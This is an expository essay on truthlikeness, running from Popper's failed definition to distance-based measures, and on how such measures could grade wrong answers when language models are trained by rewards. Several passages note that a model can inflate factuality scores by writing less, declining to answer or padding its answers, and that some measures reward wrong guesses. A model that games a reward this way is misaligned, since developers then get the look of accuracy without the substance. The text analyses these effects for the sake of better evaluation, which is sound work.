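# Rewarding the less wrong of two false answers

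## What it means for one false answer to be better than another

Truthlikeness, which philosophers also call verisimilitude, is how close a statement is to the whole truth about some question. The usual illustration is the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, though textbooks said nine until astronomers reclassified Pluto. "Nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong answers, but hardly anyone would treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

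The labels "true" and "false" cannot show that one false answer is better than another, because both answers are labelled "false". True statements can also differ in how close they are to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) ranks "between seven and nine planets" closer to the whole truth than "zero or more planets", though both are true. Some false statements even seem closer to the truth than some true ones. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, suggests that if Bob is 1.75 metres tall, the false estimate of 1.751 metres may be closer to the truth than the true statement that his height lies between 0 and 1,000 metres.

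Philosophers have worked on truthlikeness since the early 1960s, mostly to make sense of progress in science. It now also matters for training AI models. Much of that training compares a model's answers and favours the better ones, and on a hard question every answer compared may be wrong. Whoever runs the training then has to decide whether "less wrong" means anything definite, and whether to reward it.

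### Closeness, probability and vagueness

Closeness to the truth is different from probability, which is how likely a statement is to be true on the available evidence. "The solar system has zero or more planets" is as probable as a statement can be, but it is nearly useless as an answer. "The solar system has seven planets" has probability zero for anyone who knows that there are eight. Yet *Expected Truthlikeness*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that seven is as close as a false answer to this question gets. A person who knew the right number and scored answers by their chance of being correct would give both "seven" and "nine billion" a zero, which distinguishes them no better than labeling both false.

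Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who made the first serious attempt at a theory of truthlikeness, thought that the confusion of truthlikeness with probability was very old and that language had encouraged it. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) observes that "likely" comes from "like the truth", and that the Latin *verisimilis* and the German *wahrscheinlich* have similar histories. He credits the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes with keeping the two ideas apart. Xenophanes held that a person might hit on the final truth by chance and still not know it. That person's statement would be perfectly close to the truth but very uncertain.

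Closeness to the truth is also different from degree of truth, which some philosophers attribute to statements with vague words, such as "tall". "He is tall" may be truer of some men than of others, but "nine planets" is not better than "nine billion planets" in that way. *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, another supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 centimetres tall. The statement that he is exactly 178 centimetres tall contains nothing vague and is plainly false, but it is only a centimetre out. It is closer to the truth than "Alan is tall", which has a fairly high degree of truth, if there are such degrees, but from which a listener learns much less about his height.

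Popper made the same distinction. He held that every statement is either true or false, and that it also has some degree of closeness to the truth. "Nine planets" is false, not partly true, but it is close to the truth.

### Complete answers, content and the weather

A complete answer settles every part of a question, and the whole truth is the one complete answer that is true. "There are exactly nine planets" is a complete answer to how many planets there are because it gives a single number, although that number is wrong. "There are between seven and nine planets" is true but incomplete, since it leaves three numbers open.

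The content of an answer is how much it rules out. In Popper's view, a statement that excludes more possible experiences tells us more about the world. An answer with more content therefore tends to be less probable, because it has more ways of being false. Popper compared the inquirer to a judge who asks a witness for the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. A witness who recites truisms is a bad witness, even though nothing they say is false.

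Closeness to the truth must depend on something besides content and truth value, however. The false answers "nine" and "nine billion" differ in closeness, but they have the same content for practical purposes, since each excludes every number but one.

In 1974 the philosopher Pavel Tichý used a question about tomorrow's weather that has been the standard test case ever since. The question is whether it will be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. These three features are the framework, the set of basic features used to describe the question and its answers. They allow eight complete answers. Four begin with "hot" (hot, rainy, windy; hot, rainy, still; hot, dry, windy; hot, dry, still), and the other four replace "hot" with "cold".

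Suppose that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicts cold, rainy and windy weather, a second predicts cold, dry and windy weather, and a third predicts cold, dry and still weather. All three forecasts are complete and false, and they have equal content because each rules out seven of the eight possible combinations. Even so, the first forecaster clearly did best, because only the temperature was wrong, and the third did worst, because everything was wrong.

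Incomplete forecasts are harder to rank. "It will be hot" rules out four possibilities, and "it will be hot and rainy" rules out six. Both are true, and the second seems better because it has more content. "It will be cold" is false, and the four possibilities it leaves open range from a mistake about the temperature alone to a mistake about everything. A theory of truthlikeness has to choose among several defensible ways to judge how good this forecast is.

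Whether one false answer is better than another depends on the question. If a sailor asks only about the wind, the forecaster who predicted cold, dry and windy weather gave a correct answer, and the errors about heat and rain do not count. Mărginean therefore declines to compare the truthlikeness of statements on unrelated subjects. It makes little sense to ask whether the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics is closer to the truth than Darwinian evolution. This restriction does not limit comparisons in training, where the answers being compared all respond to the same question.

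### Why Popper needed the notion

Popper held that scientists never establish that their theories are true or even probable. They propose bold theories and try to refute them, and in time they usually succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the early version of this picture "a little depressing", which seems fair, because if every theory is eventually refuted, it is hard to see why replacing one with another is progress.

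The encyclopedia breaks the difficulty into three claims. Realism is the claim that inquiry aims at the truth. Optimism is the claim that inquiry has historically made progress towards that aim. Fallibilism is the claim that current theories are false, or very likely false, and will give way to other false theories. A person can hold all three only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

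Popper's favourite example was Newton's dynamics, which he regarded as refuted, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion had been before it. But Newton's theory explained more than Kepler's, explained it more precisely, and correctly predicted deviations from Kepler's laws. Popper saw no reason to stop preferring Newton's theory to Kepler's once Newton's had also been refuted. His definition of closeness to the truth, which compared the true and false consequences of two theories, failed, but some such notion is still needed.

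Popper also insisted that the notion is mainly useful for comparing theories. We can prefer a theory to a worse one without knowing how far it is from the whole truth. He thought the notion mattered most where people must work with theories they already know to be false. Someone who trains a language model on hard questions is often in that position.

### How feedback trains a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt, such as a question, and each run of the model draws one of those replies. A model might answer the planets question with "eight" in 80 runs out of 100 and with "nine" in most of the rest. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. The model that developers are training is therefore called the policy.

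Training by feedback changes those probabilities. The developers draw several answers to a prompt and get a score for each, called the reward. They then adjust the model's numerical parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable, and repeat this over many prompts. The scores or comparisons come from a judge, which can be a person, a second AI model or an ordinary computer program.

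Lambert contrasts this with instruction fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to reproduce particular texts. That stage requires good answers to imitate. Feedback only has to indicate which answers are better, so it makes sense to ask what happens when none of them is correct.

The simplest reward is binary, which turns the two labels into two numbers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. On the planets question, "eight" gets 1, while "nine" and "nine billion" both get 0.

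A graded reward can take values between 0 and 1. One common way to produce it is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the version that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, a judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total of all the positive weights. A criterion can also have a negative weight, which penalises a fault. An answer with every merit and no fault therefore earns 1. If a weather rubric has one criterion for each feature, all of equal weight, and the judge knows that the day was hot, rainy and windy, the three forecasters earn two thirds, one third and nothing.

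Instead of giving numerical scores, judges often compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. This produces a preference pair, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers use many such pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scores new answers. The chosen answer in a pair need not be true. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) built training data from pairs in which both answers are wrong, which they call "wrong-over-wrong" pairs. One of their tasks is to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is wrong, but less wrong than an answer of 11.

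A correct answer would be much more useful for training than a pair of false ones, but sometimes none is available. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will usually produce no correct answer in eight attempts. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that automatic checkers' verdicts are often less noisy than human preferences, but that positive verdicts may be rare. A widely used training method rates each answer against the others in its group, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that if all of them score zero, the method gives no basis for favouring any of them. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on this kind of training, recommends partial credit when the reward stays stuck at zero.

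In that situation the developers at least know the correct answer and can measure the model's attempts against it. But Yao and colleagues point to tasks for which no one has recorded the correct answers, or for which experts would charge too much to supply them. One of their examples is reasoning in languages with few training resources. For such tasks, the judge has to rank wrong answers without having seen the right one.

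A stronger model will succeed on questions where a weaker one failed, but the difficulty will remain on harder questions. Those matter because developers have the most to gain from training on questions that the model still gets wrong.

### Three questions

Popper warned against confusing two questions about truthlikeness: what a person means by calling one theory closer to the truth than another, and how that person knows it is. Training raises a third question, about consequences.

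Closeness to the truth is hard to define. For exact numbers of planets, it seems easy to measure by subtracting one number from the other, but less specific answers are harder to compare. Mărginean says that "between 9 and 1,000 planets" is arguably worse than "9 planets", though both are false. Yet he doubts that weaker falsehoods are always worse. For example, "between nine and nine billion" seems better than "nine billion" because it leaves some nearly correct numbers open. Subtraction also doesn't work for answers about the weather, which can't be described by a single number.

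An old argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma, holds that the notion of closeness to the truth is useless in practice. People who can find out the truth don't need to know what is close to it, and people who can't find out the truth can't find out what is close to it either. Popper replied that one guesses and then tests the guess as severely as possible. That is reasonable advice for a scientist with years to spend on a theory, but a judge without the true answers must rank thousands of answers in a training run, and the model is trained on any errors in the ranking.

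Training on closeness may not produce better answers, even if the definition is sound and the judge is reliable. If the judge prefers "nine" to "nine billion", the training makes "nine" more probable, though it is still false. The model may then move on to the correct answer, "eight", because whatever made it less wrong also makes it right more often. Or it may settle on "nine" and give that answer every time, in which case the developers have replaced an obvious error with one that many people would believe.

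## Counting what an answer gets right and wrong

One way to compare two false answers is to count what each gets right and wrong. Popper's definition of closeness to the truth takes a similar approach. In 1974 two philosophers proved that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. The reason it fails matters outside philosophy, because researchers now score the factual accuracy of AI models' texts by counting correct claims.

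### Popper's definition

A theory's consequences are the statements it entails, meaning those that must be true if the theory is true. "Theory" here covers any statement, including a weather forecast. For example, "it will be cold and rainy" entails "it will be cold", "it will be rainy" and "it will be cold or windy". A true theory has only true consequences, while a false theory has at least one false consequence, namely itself, along with some true ones. If the day turns out hot and rainy, the forecast is false but still entails the true statement "it will be rainy".

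On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, has no false consequences that B lacks, and does better than B in at least one of these respects. In symbols, where T(X) and F(X) are the sets of X's true and false consequences, A is closer than B if T(A) ⊇ T(B) and F(A) ⊆ F(B), with at least one inclusion strict.

This works well for true theories. They have no false consequences, so whichever entails more is closer to the truth. "Hot and rainy" ranks above "hot", and the whole truth ranks above everything else. Tautologies such as "it will rain or it won't", which are true whatever the weather, rank lowest.

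### Why it ranks no false theory above another

Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that by this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other theory. Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, also cites a similar result in a 1974 paper by Harris and a slightly more restricted one that Carl Hempel proved in 1970 but never published.

*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two halves. For a false theory A to be closer to the truth than a false theory B, either A must have a true consequence that B lacks, or B must have a false consequence that A lacks.

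Suppose A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Because A is false, it also has a false consequence f. A therefore entails "t and f", which is false because f is false. B does not entail "t and f", because otherwise it would also entail t. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which violates the definition.

Suppose instead that B has a false consequence f that A lacks. A is still false, so it has some false consequence g. In logic, "if g then f" is false only when g is true and f is false. Here g is false, so the statement is true. B entails it, because B entails f. A does not, because A entails g and would then also entail f. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids.

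Adding a truth to a false forecast can also add a falsehood, and removing a falsehood can also remove a truth. Suppose the day is hot and rainy. If we add the truth "rainy" to the false forecast "cold", the new forecast also entails the falsehood "cold and rainy", which the old one did not. If we instead drop the falsehood "dry" from the forecast "cold and dry", we also lose "if it is cold, it is dry", which is true because it isn't cold.

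By this count, a false theory also cannot be closer to the truth than a true one, because it has at least one false consequence and the true theory has none. Newton's dynamics, if false, is therefore no closer to the truth than a tautology.

Popper's definition compares sets of consequences. Comparing their numbers instead does not rescue it for complete answers, as a small case shows. Without the wind, there are four possible states: hot and rainy, hot and dry, cold and rainy, and cold and dry. Each statement about the weather amounts to a list of the states it allows. A complete answer allows one state and entails every statement whose list includes that state. The other three states can each be on the list or off it, so a complete answer has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 consequences. If the day is hot and rainy, a consequence is true when its list includes that state as well. That leaves two states free,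 so a false complete answer has 2 × 2 = 4 true consequences and 4 false ones. The table gives them for two forecasts.

| | "Cold and rainy" | "Cold and dry" |
|---|---|---|
| True consequences | rainy; hot or rainy; cold or rainy; rainy or dry | hot exactly when rainy; hot or dry; cold or rainy; rainy or dry |
| False consequences | cold; cold or dry; cold and rainy; hot exactly when dry | cold; cold or dry; cold and dry; dry |

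When the question includes wind again, every false complete answer entails 64 truths and 64 falsehoods. The forecaster who got only the temperature wrong therefore has the same totals as the one who got everything wrong.

### Counting the true consequences alone

Popper was drawn to a simpler definition that ignores false consequences. It counts A as closer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and at least one more. The theorem does not apply to this definition, and some false theories do count as closer to the truth than others. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this happens only when the closer theory is logically stronger, meaning that it entails everything the other does and something more.

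The encyclopedia's example is the claim that there are nine planets and all of them are green cheese. On the simpler definition, this is closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine planets. The "if" trick from the proof shows why. There are not nine planets, so "if there are nine planets, they are all green cheese" is true, and only the longer claim entails this truth. Adding a new claim, true or false, to any false theory has the same effect. Philosophers call this the child's play objection because it makes false theories too easy to improve.

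In the four-state case, "cold" has two true consequences ("cold or rainy" and the tautology). "Cold and dry" has four, even though it only adds a second mistake. A reward based on this definition would be useless for training, because a model could raise the score of any wrong answer by adding another claim to it. A self-contradictory answer would score as high as the whole truth, because it entails every statement.

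### Counting only the relevant consequences

In the table of consequences, "cold and rainy" gets credit for "rainy", as it should, but "cold and dry" gets equal credit for "hot exactly when rainy", which it implies only because it is wrong about both features. The mistake seems to be counting logical compounds of the two features when "rainy" has already counted for a forecast and "cold" against it. Several philosophers have therefore kept Popper's idea but counted only relevant consequences, though they disagree about which ones are relevant.

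Cevolani, Crupi and Festa proposed the simplest rule in 2011. It counts only what a theory entails about single basic features, such as "hot" or "dry". *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) gives the score as the number of true basic claims minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of features in the question. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" has two true claims and one false one, so it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. "Cold, dry and windy" scores −1/3, and "cold, dry and still" scores −1. The rule therefore ranks these three false forecasts, which Popper's definition could not do.

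The rule also answers the child's play objection. "Cold" alone scores −1/3. Adding "rainy and windy" raises the score to 1/3, and adding "dry and still" lowers it to −1. Some false forecasts therefore score higher than a tautology, which scores 0. How many do depends on the weight given to false claims, which Cevolani, Crupi and Festa allow to vary. If a false claim subtracts twice as much as a true one adds, "cold, rainy and windy" scores 0, the same as a tautology.

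The rule fails for statements with "or". "Hot or rainy" is true and tells the listener something, but it scores 0 because it entails neither "hot" nor "rainy". "Cold or dry or still" also scores 0, although it allows every combination except the true one. According to the encyclopedia, a theory's relevant consequences should together be equivalent to the theory, so that no information is lost. Such a rule violates this general requirement.

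Schurz and Weingartner meet this requirement by also counting "or" statements in which every part matters. "Cold or windy" doesn't count as a consequence of "cold", for example, because the entailment would still hold if any other claim replaced "windy". Their definition ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry". In a later numerical version, an "or" statement scores lower the more alternatives it contains. "Hot or dry" scores 1/6, and the weaker "hot or dry or windy" scores 1/9.

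Cevolani and Festa use partial consequences instead. "Hot or rainy" leaves six of the eight weather combinations open, and four of those six are hot, so the share of hot combinations rises from a half to two thirds. The share of rainy ones rises by the same amount. They subtract one half from each share and double the result, which gives 1/3 for "hot", 1/3 for "rainy" and 0 for "windy". Dividing the total by the three features gives a score of about 0.22. "Cold or dry or still" scores about −0.14, so the two statements are now in the right order. Plain lists of features score the same as before.

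These repairs agree on plain lists but differ on some vaguer answers. Cevolani and Festa's measure gives "hot or dry" a score of 0 and "hot or dry or windy" about 0.05, so it ranks the weaker truth above the stronger one, while Schurz and Weingartner's order does the reverse. Cevolani and Festa also prove that their measure gives the same ranking as one built on a different idea, the average similarity between the true state and the states that a statement allows.

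Another dispute concerns false answers that offer alternatives, such as describing a hot, windy day as "cold or still" rather than "cold". Both repairs imply that "cold or still" is closer to the truth, because it commits the speaker to less that is false. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto disagrees, because it gives less information and the best case it allows is no closer to the truth than the best case "cold" allows. A judge would have to take a side whenever a model added a second wrong answer as an alternative to the first.

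The encyclopedia lists other limits. Schurz and Weingartner's original definition, which compares sets, still never ranks a falsehood above a truth, even if the truth is a tautology. Their numerical version fixes this but assumes that a theory has finitely many relevant consequences. The approach works well for a handful of weather features but is harder to extend to theories containing words such as "all" and "some". The results also depend on which features count as basic.

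### Partial truth as an average

Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, estimates how well the claims a statement makes fit the facts, given the available evidence. This is a more modest aim than measuring the statement's distance from the whole truth. Each elementary claim gets a value from 0 to 1. For a quantity, the error is divided by a chosen scale and the result is subtracted from 1, with a minimum value of 0. If the scale is the true number of planets, eight, then "nine planets" gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. "Sixteen" and "nine billion" both get 0, because the rule does not distinguish between errors of eight or more.

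A statement made up of several claims gets the average of their values. Earlier versions of the theory averaged two claims at a time, so the result depended on how the claims were grouped. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0, combining the first pair first gave 0.375, and combining the last pair first gave 0.625. Romero now averages all the claims together, which gives 0.5. He also requires that the claims be consistent and that none of them follow from the others. "Cold and rainy" therefore can't count as a third claim beside "cold" and "rainy", which keeps the compound claims that made Popper's definition fail out of the average.

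Plain averaging rewards padding. In Romero's example, a laboratory report predicts that a specimen has an electrical resistance of 10 ohms, but the measured value is 100, so the prediction scores 0.1. If the report also contains nine accurate claims about marks on the specimen holder, each scoring 1, the average rises to 0.91, although the prediction is no better. Romero proposes weighting each claim's score by its relevance to the question and dividing the sum by the total weight. If the nine extra claims have zero weight, the score stays at 0.1. But someone has to set the weights, and Romero grants that many claims with small positive weights can still outweigh an important error.

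The choice of scale can also change which of two descriptions scores higher. Suppose the true values of two resistances are 100 and 200 ohms. One description gives them as 90 and 240, another as 98 and 250. If each error is counted as a fraction of the true value, the second description scores higher, at 0.865 to 0.85. If both errors are counted as fractions of a 200-ohm operating range, the first scores higher, at 0.875 to 0.87. Romero thinks both scales can be defensible, depending on the purpose.

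Splitting a claim can change the score even when the scale stays fixed. The description "90 and 240 ohms" scores 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose we replace "the second resistance is 240 ohms" with two claims that together mean the same thing, "it is at least 240 ohms" and "it is at most 240 ohms". The true value is 200, so "at most 240" is correct and scores 1, while "at least 240" scores 0.8. The average of the three claims is now 0.9, so the score has risen by 0.05 although the description is no more accurate. Romero fixes the list of elementary claims before comparing anything, but offers no general method for choosing it.

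An average also lets good claims make up for bad ones. Two claims worth 1 and 0.4 average 0.7, which beats two claims worth 0.6 each, even though the 0.4 claim is the worst of the four. Romero accepts this for his purpose, but wants any essential requirement checked separately. For example, a medical answer that names the right drug but gives a lethal dose shouldn't pass because its average is high enough.

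### Scoring a text claim by claim

When every claim is either true or false, Romero's unweighted average is the share of claims that are true. AI researchers were already using that share to evaluate long answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a trusted source such as Wikipedia and reports the percentage that the source supports. In the paper's opening illustration, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10%, whereas both would score zero under a method that required complete accuracy.

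Min and colleagues tried this on biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems. Human annotators revised a machine-made list of atomic facts for each biography, and other annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the experiment showed why a single verdict on a whole text is so uninformative. Even among ChatGPT's individual sentences, 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of each system's human score. They caution that it is less reliable on individual facts. Yao and colleagues later used scores of this kind to rank wrong biographies for training.

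Like Romero's unweighted average, FActScore weights every claim equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a newer open-source version, does the same. So a biography with nine trivial true claims and one serious error scores 90%.

FActScore also divides by the number of claims in the answer, whereas Cevolani, Crupi and Festa divide by the number of features in the question. The table compares the two methods for a day that is hot, rainy and windy.

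| Forecast | True claims | False claims | True minus false, divided by three | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Rainy | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 100% |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 67% |
| Cold | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | 0% |
| Cold, dry, windy | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | 33% |
| Cold, dry, still | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0% |

If answers are scored by the share of their claims that are true, "rainy" scores as high as the whole truth, and an answer with only one claim, a false one, scores as low as an answer with three false claims. Popper's bad witness, who recites truisms, would get a perfect score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing less or by declining to answer. They recommend reporting how often it declines and how many facts it gives. *It's All Training* (2026), which still uses FActScore, reports the number of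 facts alongside the score and notes that more specific claims give more to check. "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general" is safer than a sentence that also gives the years of his birth and death.

Other successors also score how much information an answer gives. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. An example in *FactReasoner* (2025) has a precision of 0.43 and, with K set to 7, a final score of 0.57. Those figures fit an answer with six supported claims out of fourteen. With the same K, an answer containing only one claim, a correct one, would have perfect precision but a final score of only 0.25. The score depends on K, however, and there is no neutral way to decide how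 many facts a good answer should contain.

### How the splitting changes the score

Romero's resistance example has a direct counterpart in these tools. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares how two earlier systems, RefChecker and VeriScore, split a short text about France into claims. The text places France in Europe and gives its population as 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims, one about the location and one covering everything about the population. RefChecker extracts four, with separate claims for the year and the excluded departments. If only the year were wrong, and the checker faulted only the claim containing it, the same text would score 50% with VeriScore and 75% with RefChecker.

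On longer texts, VeriScore can find more claims than RefChecker. From the same 200 GPT-4 answers, VeriScore extracted 10,686 claims and RefChecker extracted 5,198. Very small claims can lose the context a checker needs. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is hard to verify without a year.

Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, keeps the main claim and its qualifications together for checking but scores them separately, so a wrong year makes only one unit false. It also removes repeated claims. If a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there, the system may extract the Corinthians claim twice, once with each trophy. If that claim were false and both trophy claims were true, the sentence would score 50% with the repeat and 67% without it.

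Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones on 157 ChatGPT biographies. With five different models doing the splitting and checking, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average. Scoring each claim together with its qualifications raised the average error to between 9 and 10 points. TriQua's advantage is modest, and the human scores are also shares of atomic facts, which favors a system that splits texts in a similar way. Errors of this size would seldom put a very bad biography above a very good one, but they could easily reverse the order of two wrong answers of similar quality, and training on comparisons involves many such pairs.

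No single size of claim seems to be best. In a 2025 experiment cited in *CREDENCE* (2026), Lu and colleagues trained a model to split texts in whatever way made the checker most confident, and they found that the best size depended on the checker. Individual claims can also earn partial marks, as in *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), where a partly supported claim earns half a point. Min and colleagues had avoided partial marks because annotators may disagree about what counts as partial support, and they intended smaller claims to make partial marks unnecessary.

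Splitting can also lose information that no individual claim contains. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a generated paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that scored 100% on FActScore. Wikipedia supported every atomic fact in it, but some were about an American football figure and others about a swimmer of the same name. The paragraph falsely presented them as one man, but that claim was not in the list of atomic facts, so the procedure could not count it as an error.

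## Measuring how far an answer lies from the truth

Unlike claim-by-claim scoring, the likeness approach evaluates an answer as a whole, by how closely the situations it allows resemble the actual one. Pavel Tichý in 1974 and Risto Hilpinen in 1976 proposed it independently, after Popper's definition had failed. Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie later developed it into competing numerical measures.

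The approach first assigns a number to the distance between any two complete answers. It then extends those distances to incomplete answers, such as "it will be cold", which leave several possibilities open. Philosophers have never agreed on how to extend them, and the method they choose can determine whether a vague wrong answer scores better than a specific one.

### Distance between complete answers

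When the answer is a number, the obvious distance is the absolute difference. "Nine planets" is 1 away from the truth, and "nine billion planets" is 8,999,999,992 away. For the weather, Tichý's measure counts the features on which two complete answers disagree. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1, "cold, dry and windy" at 2, and "cold, dry and still" at 3. If we picture the eight possible states of the weather as the corners of a cube, with one direction for each feature, the distance between two states is the number of edges on the shortest route between them.

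Both rules behave like ordinary distances. Only identical answers are at distance zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third answer is never shorter than the direct route. In *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures for nomic and actual truthlikeness*, Kuipers also scales distances to run from 0 to 1. For the weather, this means dividing the number of mistakes by three.

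Even the first step involves choices. Absolute difference puts "zero planets" (8 away) closer to the truth than "seventeen planets" (9 away), whereas a rule based on ratios would reverse that order. Counting mistakes treats all features alike, but a farmer might care three times as much about rain as about heat or wind. If a mistake about rain counts as 3, "hot, dry and windy" is at distance 3 and "cold, rainy and still" is at distance 2, although it contains more mistakes. Someone has to choose these weights, as with the relevance weights in Romero's average. The count also assumes that heat, rain and wind are the right basic features, which David Miller disputed.

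### Scoring an incomplete answer

"It will be cold" allows four states of the weather. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, those states contain one, two, two and three mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "extension problem" for the problem of turning such a list into a single number.

Most proposals use some of the following quantities. The minimum is the distance of the nearest allowed state from the truth, and the maximum is the distance of the furthest. The sum adds up the distances of all the allowed states, and the average divides that sum by the number of allowed states. Min-sum, in the encyclopedia's simple version, is halfway between the minimum and the sum. The table gives all five for a hot, rainy and windy day. A lower number means that the answer is closer to the truth.

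| Forecast | Mistakes in each allowed state | Minimum | Maximum | Average | Sum | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Any weather at all | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot, dry | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
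| Cold | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The encyclopedia's own table of averages has 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold". These seem to be slips, since the distances add up to 4 and 8 and each forecast allows four states.)

All five measures agree on complete answers, which allow only one state. Developers who train a model on questions whose answer is a single number can therefore ignore the extension problem. They could also avoid it on other questions by requiring complete answers, but then the model would have to guess whenever it did not know.

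The minimum measures how close an answer is to being true, but it gives every true answer a perfect score, even "any weather at all". Hilpinen therefore combined it with the maximum, which is lower for answers that rule out the remote possibilities. He defined one answer as closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. So "cold and dry" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", because they have the same maximum and "cold and dry" has the lower minimum.

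But Hilpinen's definition leaves many pairs unranked and never places a false answer above a true one. In 1977 Niiniluoto suggested averaging the minimum and maximum distances, which solves both problems. "Hot, rainy and still" then scores 1 and ranks above "any weather at all", which scores 1.5.

A measure that uses only the smallest and largest distances from the truth ignores everything between them. Suppose one person says that the number of planets is 8, 9, 10 or 1,000, and another says that it is 8, 998, 999 or 1,000. Both answers have a minimum distance of 0 and a maximum of 992, so they get the same score, although the first is plainly better. Average distance distinguishes them, at about 249 for the first and 743 for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* makes the same objection in general terms, using clusters of states near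 the truth and far from it.

Tichý and Oddie favoured the average, which takes every allowed state into account. For forecasts that simply list features, the average is the sum of 0 for each correct feature, 1 for each wrong one and ½ for each omitted one, so "cold and dry" scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. The average agrees with Cevolani and Festa's measure on such lists because both depend only on the number of right features minus the number of wrong ones. For answers with "or", each feature adds the share of allowed states in which it is wrong.

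The sum mainly measures vagueness, because every additional false possibility increases it, and remote possibilities increase it most. Nobody has proposed it as a complete measure of distance from the truth. It would rank "cold, dry and still" (3) ahead of "cold" (8), so adding two mistakes to the forecast would improve its score. Niiniluoto used the sum in place of Hilpinen's maximum, as a finer measure of how informative an answer is, and combined it with the minimum to get min-sum.

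### When average and min-sum disagree

In the table, average and min-sum rank two false forecasts in opposite orders. By average, "cold and dry" is closer to the truth, at a distance of 2.5, than "cold, dry and still", at 3. By min-sum, "cold, dry and still" is closer, at 3, and "cold and dry" is at 3.5. If developers used these distances to set the reward, the choice of measure would decide whether the vaguer or the more specific wrong forecast got the higher one.

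Min-sum gives the specific forecast a better score because that forecast leaves fewer possibilities open. That seems a poor reason here, since the extra information is false. The forecaster who said "still" made the same two mistakes as the other forecaster and added a third.

This would also harm training. Once a model has answered "cold and dry", adding "windy" improves its min-sum score from 3.5 to 2, and adding "still" improves it to 3, so the model gains by guessing about the wind even when the guess is wrong. Under the average measure, a correct guess improves the score by half a point and a wrong one worsens it by the same amount. Min-sum also puts "any weather at all" at distance 6, twice as far from the truth as the forecast that is wrong about everything, so a model trained on it would learn never to admit ignorance.

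These results depend on how large the sum is allowed to become. In Niiniluoto's own formula, as Kuipers gives it, distances run from 0 to 1, and the sum for an answer is divided by the sum for all possible states:

distance = γ × minimum + γ′ × (sum for the answer ÷ sum for all states)

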